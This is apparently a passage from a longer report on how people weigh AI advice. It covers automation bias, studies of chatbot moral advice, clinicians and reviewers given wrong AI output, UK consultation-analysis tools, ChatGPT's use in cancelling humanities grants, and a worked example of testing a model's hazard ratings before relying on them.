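A person advised by an AI system can make either of two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the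 example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### Own answer first, then advice

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of similar age and with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

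When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, members of the public switched to the wrong answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. These figures allow for differences in knowledge of AI and in practice scores. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading, because it counts every failure to switch as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests that it includes people who already had the right answer.

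Only the cadets were affected by how confident the advice sounded. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still in testing, while the public reacted almost equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The experiment can't show whether forming an opinion first protects people from bad advice, because all the participants formed one first and all were short of time.

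### Advice that changes moral views

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. Each participant in an online experiment then read one of six such answers and judged a trolley dilemma. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. It had almost the same effect when the researchers attributed it to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT.

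Participants underestimated this influence. Most (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they believed they would have made alone still differed depending on which advice they had read.

The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, and these attentive readers may have been easier to influence. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can compare the effects of the two kinds of advice but can't measure how much either one changed people's judgments.

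Contradictory advice pushes users in different directions, so its effects partly cancel out across a population, whereas consistent advice would push everyone the same way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers to the two trolley dilemmas shifted in one direction from one version to the next, becoming more utilitarian (giving more weight to the total consequences).

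Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested consistent advice directly. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from outcomes, and 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better overall result, so the two principles conflict. In the other half it would not, so both principles reject the act. If R_i is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first half and R_c the share in the second, the standard formulas for the two inclinations are:

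outcome-based: U = R_c − R_i

rule-based: D = R_i / (1 − U)

A person who rejects nine of the ten acts that bring no overall gain, and five of the ten acts that bring one, has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83.

Each model strengthened the inclination it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and 0.98 in outcome-based inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. With a difference of 0.53, a random member of the rule-based group would score higher on rule-based inclination than a random member of the other group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the models had no effect.

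Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers. Participants also had 20 conversations with a model that always argued from one principle, which is more one-sided argument than most users encounter.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the models also affected political views. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 new policies, including mandatory vaccination, freer access to abortion, gun restrictions and government surveillance. The rule-based model strengthened participants' inclination toward rule-based judgment, which in turn lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based model had no significant effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-based thinkers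 prefer to leave things as they are because they avoid taking an active part in something that might be wrong.

The evidence for this political effect is weaker than the evidence for the change in moral views. The reported indirect effects estimate how much of a model's influence on support passes through one measured inclination, but they don't show that overall support for any policy fell. The rule-based model also weakened people's outcome-based inclination, which could have affected support in the opposite direction.

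### Risk scores that change the goal

A prediction can change people's priorities even when no argument accompanies it. *Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports a housing experiment with 458 lay participants, whom Pokharel and colleagues later compared with language models. Some participants saw only descriptions of the households, while others also saw a statistical model's prediction of each household's risk (low, medium or high) of needing help again after each service. In each of ten pairs, one household was more vulnerable and the other had the better predicted outcome in transitional housing.

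In a later task, participants saw only the predictions, and the researchers used their choices to sort them into those who put the most vulnerable household first and those who put the best outcome first. The table shows how many times out of ten each group had chosen the household with the better predicted outcome in the earlier task.

| | Descriptions only | Descriptions and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
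| People who put vulnerability first | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| People who put outcomes first | 4.1 | 6.8 |

The two groups made similar choices without the scores, but with them each group followed its own goal much more consistently, and their choices diverged.

The scores also seem to have changed some people's goals. Of the 35 people who had not seen any predictions before the sorting task, 34% put outcomes first, compared with 65% of the 126 who had. Kube and colleagues infer that about a third of people switch from vulnerability to outcomes after seeing such predictions, although the group of 35 is small.

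The scores did not include a recommendation for either household. If caseworkers respond as these lay people did, a service whose rules put the most vulnerable first could weaken that policy by adding predicted outcomes to the file. How often this would change a decision depends on how precise the scores are. In random pairs from real records, the two goals led to different choices only 1.5% of the time when the scores used three risk levels, but 33.5% of the time when they gave exact probabilities.

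### How people rate AI moral reasoning

People often rate AI moral reasoning highly when they don't know its source. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as an armed robbery, is or isn't wrong. University students had written one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better in almost every respect, including virtue and trustworthiness. When they later learned that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, they could identify it more often than they would have by chance. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style.

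*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with a tougher standard, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. To reduce differences in style, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example. Online participants, business students and a panel of ethics scholars and clergy rated GPT-4's and Appiah's answers about equally useful, without knowing who wrote which. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Meincke and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated GPT-4o's advice above the same column's.

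In the main experiment, with 642 people, 72.6% of those who had not yet seen any advice said they would prefer it from a human expert. Among people who read both the human's and the AI's answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were shown, and 46.3% did when they were hidden. Reading the advice seems to have mattered more than knowing its source, though part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may come from a change in the question, from whose advice people would want to which answer was more useful.

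People may also give lower ratings to text they suspect an AI wrote. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked 153 people to guess whether a human or one of two older GPT-3.5 models had written a justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with justifications they believed were AI-written, whoever had written them. But the participants formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have disliked a justification first and then attributed it to an AI.

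These findings are compatible with those of Krügel and colleagues, who found that naming ChatGPT as the source hardly reduced the advice's influence. Someone can prefer a human adviser and still be persuaded by a machine's argument. Labelling advice as coming from an AI therefore does little to stop people from following it.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to check the AI's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting reoffending. All four that did not detect it tested specialists on their own kind of work.

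Specialists can still be badly misled. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
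|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop comes from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice, but other experiments do show harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below its unaided level. In another study, of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), showing clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect them.

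In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents at two levels of training received written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. The odds of automation bias among the more senior residents were about 0.09 times those among the juniors. If juniors showed the bias in half of cases, seniors would show it in about 8%. With only 20 residents, however, the true difference could be much smaller.

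Warning people about AI error may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from an AI in a simulated medical task. Another remedy is for the AI to withhold some of its predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led them to miss more real problems.

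### When a reviewer improves on the model

Suppose that a model is right with probability a, and that a reviewer keeps its correct answers with probability k and corrects its wrong ones with probability c. Together they are right with this probability:

team accuracy = ak + (1 − a)c

A reviewer improves on the model only if they correct more answers than they spoil. If the model is right 90% of the time and the reviewer overturns 5% of its correct answers, the reviewer must correct more than 45% of its wrong answers to improve the results. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer makes the results worse even if they correct every wrong answer.

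In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, a radiologist who accepted all of the last 40 AI suggestions would have been 70% accurate. At the rates in the table, the least experienced radiologists would have scored about 62% and the most experienced about 71%.

Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Their median diagnostic score was 76% with a language model and 74% without, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in physicians' performance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are also trained in AI.

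A court experiment gave better results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to check debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. It tests each case against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages that support its answers. Sixty-six law students reviewed real cases from Los Angeles, some with the assistant and some without. The table shows accuracy on four of the requirements.

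| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by about a quarter. Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven, but this advantage was not statistically significant. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided.

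The gain is less certain for the most serious errors, because they were rare. Students working alone rejected the request in eight of 11 reviews where a defect should have blocked the judgment, and students with the assistant did so in nine of 11. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four and might check less. But the court's existing reviews would be easy to improve on. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had defects of this kind.

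The assistant's citations let a reviewer check an answer faster than they could find it themselves. The flood town's planning officer can check a quoted damage figure the same way, but she can't look up in any document whether the wall matters more than the clinic.

### What the final say guarantees

When an agency states that a human makes the final decision, that person has the formal power to reject the model's assessment but may not notice its errors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses Avola, a Dutch benefits tool whose official description gives caseworkers the final say. Caseworkers may trust the tool because it seems simply to apply the law, and if they miss an error, an eligible person could lose benefits. The paper identifies this danger but does not measure how often it happens.

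People may also make little use of their power to overrule a tool. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes a US county that ranks homeless people for housing with a risk score from 1 to 10. Staff can request an exception when they think the score is wrong, but they rarely do. This could mean that the scores are usually right, that requests take too much effort, or that staff defer to the tool. A tool's influence can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

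*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that reviewers can correct only the cases they see. If the town's hydrologist checks only the areas that a model marks as high risk, she will catch false alarms but miss any dangerous area that the model marked as safe.

Leaving the final decision to a person also identifies someone to blame, but that alone doesn't make the person responsible in any useful sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ties responsibility to understanding the system's behaviour and being able to influence it. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician needs knowledge, attention, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. A caseworker with four minutes per file may lack most of these and still have to answer for errors. Fear of blame could even lead reviewers to defer to the tool. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people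 blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and overruling a tool is more visibly an action than letting its answer stand.

An institution can measure what its reviewers contribute. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, then counting changes for the worse as well as for the better. It describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% accurate after, but many recommendations could have changed in each direction without moving the average much. The planning officer could write down her own ranking before she reads the model's. Nobody could say which ranking was correct, but the council would learn how often she changes hers after seeing the model's.

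## Using AI assessments in policy: practice, rules and tests before reliance

An official who handles one case at a time can compare a language model's answer with her own, but governments now also run these models over tens of thousands of documents at once, too many to compare one by one. In most documented cases, ministries use the models to sort what the public has written to them. In one US case, officials used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel, and a court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional.

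### Sorting consultation responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for ministries, developed a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. Consult lists the themes that recur in the answers to each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. Counting the responses under each theme produces a ranking of respondents' concerns.

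Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials looked at the themes Consult had assigned and corrected them where they disagreed. The evaluation measures agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of themes that both the tool and the reviewer assign to a response, FP the number that only the tool assigns, and FN the number that only the reviewer assigns. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average score was 0.76, and reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

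Makinson and colleagues describe the resulting theme rankings as near-identical to the reviewers' and call these rankings the key driver of policy recommendations. In their example question, no theme moved more than one place out of ten (Spearman's rho = 0.98), but the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the corrected counts were 250 and 329, so a minister who asked for the respondents' main concern would have received a different answer from each ranking.

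Consult also often missed concerns that weren't on its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means Consult had recorded no reason where the reviewer saw one. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or for responses that were merely negative. They later said that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced first. Keeping more of that list would help, because an unexpected objection may be the most useful result of a consultation.

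### Reviewers who see the tool's answer first

In the largest evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a 2025 consultation on health and disability benefits (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The table compares its results with those from Scotland and from a review of the water industry.

| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, two sets of human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
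| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier evaluation) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Incubator concludes from the disability figures that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But the comparison favours Consult because the reviewers all started from its answers. Two people who separately correct the same draft will usually differ from each other more than either differs from the draft. If each changes two of ten labels and they choose different ones, each differs from the draft in two places and from the other in four. Consult could therefore agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other, even if the reviewers were careless and Consult's themes were mediocre.

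The Department for Transport tested a similar tool both ways. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool's F1 score for assigning themes was 0.75 when human analysts worked without seeing its output, and 0.93 when they corrected its output. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the output may not explain the whole difference. The 0.75 score is still the better guide to whether people would have reached the same result unaided. The department also found that, on questions two people had coded as well, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

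The water review shows how a headline figure can exaggerate agreement. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. If agreement means an identical set of themes, Consult can match both groups only where they match each other, which is at most 55% of cases. Its average agreement with a single group must therefore be between about 42% (83/2) and 69% ((83 + 55)/2). Consult still scores slightly higher on the F1 scores in the table, which are a fairer comparison.

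Using AI to sort consultation responses saves a lot of time and money. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Department for Transport estimates that its own tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

Ministries differ on how much people should still check. In its announcement of the Scottish results, the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, promised that officials would always review both the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. The Department for Transport recommends that people review the list of themes but treats a formal check of the sorting as optional. Its tool found only about 75% of the human analysts' themes in the blind test, which is a good reason to focus on checking the list. But the Scottish counts show that sorting errors can change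 which concern ranks first. A ministry could check a random sample of responses and use it to correct the totals, much as a small survey can correct a synthetic public.

Canada's government has published less about how it reached its conclusions. *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), from the country's industry department, ISED, reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses in October 2025. The department analysed the responses with survey software and its own set of language models. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* says that the official takeaways echo much of what the prime minister and the responsible minister had already argued for, and that it is unclear how they were extracted. The news site then did its own count, *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, in which the four most common themes were economic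 growth, ethical harms, environmental harms and productivity, in that order. BetaKit also had to choose its themes, so its ranking doesn't prove that the official takeaways are wrong. But without a published method, outsiders can't tell how far those takeaways reflect the responses, the models or the ministers' existing views.

### ChatGPT and the cancelled grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), the judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, describes in detail how officials chose which grants to cancel.

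Presidential orders had required agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. The agency's staff rated each grant's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created that year, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, used ChatGPT to check grants that staff had marked "not applicable" for links to DEI. He pasted in short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and stay under 120 characters. Neither official read the grant applications.

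ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

The prompt made such answers likely. Fox didn't define DEI, and the words "at all" meant that almost any connection to it could count. ChatGPT also had to give its verdict before its explanation, so unless it reasoned beforehand, the explanation could only justify an answer it had already given. Because ChatGPT was assessing grants that staff had cleared, it could add grants to the termination list but not remove any. Every "yes" for one of those grants contradicted the agency's own reviewers, so the staff ratings could have served as a check. But Fox was looking for more grants to terminate, and he treated the contradictions as grants to add to the list.

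In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). According to SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*, her reasons were that officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense.

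The cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had identified every DEI project correctly, because the officials would still have been selecting grants by viewpoint and acting without authority. The ruling shows that an agency needs to establish who may make a decision, and on what grounds, before it asks how well a model would make it. It doesn't set general conditions for using AI in government, because it comes from one trial court and rests on free-speech law, equal protection and this agency's own statute.

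### Tests of policy advice

Two studies have directly compared models' policy advice with that of specialists. The earlier one, *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT* (Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin, 2024), gave ChatGPT a questionnaire that almost 800 climate-policy researchers had already answered. ChatGPT agreed with the majority of the researchers on eight of ten statements about carbon pricing.

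The AI's priorities were much less like the experts'. Asked how important effectiveness, efficiency, equity and feasibility are in judging a policy, it gave all four the maximum score. Only 6.5% of the experts did that, while a third gave the maximum to just one. As a group, the experts put effectiveness clearly first and efficiency last. Rating all four as extremely important doesn't help a government choose between a cheaper policy and a fairer one.

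ChatGPT's ratings were also inconsistent. It scored cap-and-trade, in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits, higher than a carbon tax on three of the four criteria and equal on the fourth. Yet it rated the carbon tax as more important, 4 out of 5 against 3. No weighting of the four criteria could justify that. When the researchers pointed out the discrepancy, it offered further considerations, such as simplicity and political viability, although the feasibility criterion already covered political support. When they asked again for the main criteria, it left out effectiveness.

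These results come from an old model, and mostly from single answers. They are still useful because Salekpay and colleagues sometimes agreed with ChatGPT over the experts. ChatGPT rated cap-and-trade as more effective than the experts did, and subsidies for adopting clean technology as less efficient, and the researchers thought published evidence supported both ratings. A score based only on agreement with the experts would have counted them as errors.

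In the second study, *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security and removed the recommendations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each read the rest of every paper and wrote new recommendations. Three experts then ranked the two models' recommendations and the original ones without knowing who had written them. DeepSeek-R1's came first for nine of the ten papers, GPT-4o's came last for nine, and the human researchers' usually came second.

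DeepSeek-R1's proposals were more specific. For delivery riders on low incomes, it suggested calculating pension contributions on 40% to 50% of the average wage, and it cited Germany's exemption for very small jobs. But in their comments, the experts rated it below the human researchers on controlling costs and risks, and they expected its proposals to meet more resistance. Its feasibility assessment for the riders' scheme described the cost as controllable because more people would pay in, but gave no estimate of how many more would be needed.

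Part of DeepSeek-R1's lead may come from how the researchers prepared the texts. They condensed the original paragraphs into bullet points to hide which recommendations were written by humans, and used DeepSeek-R1 for the first draft. Other people checked that the meaning hadn't changed, but condensing tends to remove details, and the experts praised the model's version partly for its specific detail. The papers also date from 2024, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been trained on some of them. One of the study's authors works for Baichuan, another Chinese AI company.

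Nobody carried out any of the recommendations, so the ranking shows which ones looked best to three readers. It is useful to a ministry that wants a wider choice of proposals to examine, but it is much weaker evidence that a proposal would work, especially when the experts' main doubts concern money and resistance, which are common reasons policies fail.

### Whose judgement should count

For questions of fact, agreement with experts is a stand-in for accuracy, useful only until better evidence is available. If the published data contradict the experts on how well cap-and-trade works, a model should follow the data. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in a test of recommendations for care homes and child-protection services. Expert raters give one score for how well a recommendation fits the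 evidence in an inspection report and another for how well it matches the human author's recommendation. A model can score well on the first and badly on the second if the human author missed something.

Experts have no similar claim to settle questions of value. Of the climate researchers in Salekpay and colleagues' survey, 27% favoured environmentally friendly economic growth, 28% favoured shrinking the economy, and 45% thought policy should disregard growth. Their views varied with their discipline and country. Emissions data can inform that dispute, but the decision about how much prosperity to give up for other goals belongs to the people who would live with the result, or to representatives with the legal power to make it for them.

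Elected representatives can disagree too, as the grants case shows. The president ordered agencies to end DEI funding, but Congress had told the Endowment to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities. According to Collins, McMahon accepted that a new administration may pursue its own lawful funding priorities, but not that it may suppress ideas it dislikes. Before prompting a model to apply "the government's priorities", someone has to determine which branch of government has authority over the decision.

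When a decision concerns one person, that person also has a claim to correct treatment under the law, whatever most people would prefer. One of the cancelled grants had required a philosopher to take leave from her teaching job. The statute allowed particular consequences if a recipient failed to meet a grant's purposes, but she had not failed to meet them. Even if the model classified 95% of grants correctly, that wouldn't show that it had classified hers correctly or that the classification was a lawful reason to stop paying.

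A serious argument for using AI assessments is that human judgements vary a great deal, even on simple tasks. In the disability consultation, two reviewers who started from the same suggested themes ended up with identical ones only 65% of the time. Physicians split on many of the dilemmas in Chandak and colleagues' study, and some judges are consistently stricter than others, so a person's treatment can depend on who handles the case. A model with a fixed prompt will often treat similar cases more alike, and outsiders can test it on thousands of invented cases, which no official would tolerate. On this view, a model should be compared with real officials, who get tired, rather than with perfect judgement.

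How far this argument succeeds depends on the kind of error. The typical error of a judge, measured as the root mean squared error, has two parts:

error² = bias² + noise²

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and noise is random variation around it. Suppose the true danger of a hazard is known, and officials rate it with no bias but a noise of 2 points. A model has a bias of 1.5 points and a noise of only 0.3, so its typical error is 1.53, which is smaller than a single official's error of 2. But averaging reduces noise, so two officials who average their ratings have an error of 1.41, which is smaller than the model's.

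If the officials share the same 1.5-point bias, averaging their judgments helps much less, because it removes only the noise. The agency would then need 45 officials to do better than the model. Agencies often can't assemble such a panel, so a consistent model may well be an improvement on factual questions. To find out, the agency has to measure the bias of both the officials and the model, which requires cases with known outcomes.

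Consistency is a weaker argument for using a model when there is no correct answer. Two councillors who disagree about whether to choose the flood wall or the clinic may have different values. A model that always chooses the wall removes the disagreement by applying one set of values to everyone, including residents of any other council that uses it. Officials can also reduce unwanted variation through clearer rules, second opinions and averaging. Fox's prompt applied the same question to every grant, and that consistency meant its faults affected more people.

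### A test before ranking ten hazards

Suppose the flood town's emergency planning agency wants a model to rate ten local hazards from 0 to 10. It will write and fund an emergency plan for every hazard rated 6 or more. Before relying on the ratings, the agency can test the model against people at modest cost. Its lawyers should first confirm that the rules in force at the time allow this use.

The agency then recruits a reference group of ten specialists, including three dam and river engineers, because the ratings concern likelihood and harm. They rate the hazards before seeing any of the model's answers, because the blind and corrected results differed in the transport evaluation. The council decides separately which plans to pay for first, and it can consult residents about that.

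The agency's prompt defines the ratings as a measure of expected deaths and damage over the next ten years, and the agency gives the model the same local records as the specialists. It saves the prompt, the exact model version and the settings. It runs the prompt 20 times with the hazards in alphabetical order and 20 times in reverse. If ratings from single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of all 40 has a standard error of about 0.16.

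Before looking at the results, the agency writes down what would count as a failure:

- the model rates a hazard below 6 when the specialists rate it 7 or more
- reversing the list changes which hazards get a plan

These are invented results for the ten hazards:

| Hazard | Specialists | Model, A to Z | Model, Z to A | Model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
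| Heatwave | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Dam failure | 7.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Winter storm | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Flu epidemic | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Power cut | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Chemical spill | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Water contamination | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Bridge collapse | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Landslide | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The model appears to rank the hazards in much the same order as the specialists do. Spearman's rho between the specialists' ratings and the model's average ratings is 0.88, although with only ten hazards the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.97. The model's ratings are on average 0.75 points lower, a modest gap. An assessor who saw only these results would probably recommend the model.

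At the action threshold, the specialists' ratings lead to six plans and the model's to four, with none for the power cut or the dam. Adding 0.75 to all the model's ratings would bring the power cut above the line but leave the dam below it, at 5.35. The model therefore fails the first condition. It also fails the second, because the winter storm gets a plan only when it is listed first.

The spread of the ratings helps to explain the result for the dam. The three engineers rated it 9.3 on average, while the other seven specialists rated it 6.3. The model never rated it above 6 in 40 runs. Its ratings were consistently closer to those of the specialists who knew less about dams, and readers could easily mistake that consistency for confidence.

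The agency should then work out what the error would cost. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 500 chance of failing each year and would cause £100 million of damage, and that a warning plan would prevent a quarter of it. The plan would save an average of £50,000 a year and cost £20,000, so leaving it out would lose £30,000 a year, before counting lives. An unnecessary plan for a chemical spill would waste at most £20,000.

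Since missing a hazard is worse here than making an unnecessary plan, the agency could lower the model's threshold to 4.5. That would catch all six of the specialists' hazards and add only the chemical spill. But the agency would have picked 4.5 after seeing the answers, so the new threshold might not work for other hazards. The same is true if it rewrites the prompt until the dam's rating rises. The agency would need to test either change on hazards it didn't use to choose that change. Until the model passes, the agency can use its answers to prompt discussion, as long as the specialists look at all ten hazards, not only those the model rates highly.

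A model that passes needs testing again after every update, and the agency should keep the old results for comparison. Suppose a new version raises its rating for a power cut from 5.6 to 6.1, lowers its rating for a flu epidemic from 6.2 to 5.8, and leaves the rest unchanged. Rho falls only from 0.88 to 0.87, and the average rating changes by 0.01. Yet the town would gain a plan for power cuts and lose its plan for a flu epidemic. The specialists' ratings will also go out of date, for example after repairs to the dam, so the agency has to collect new ones.
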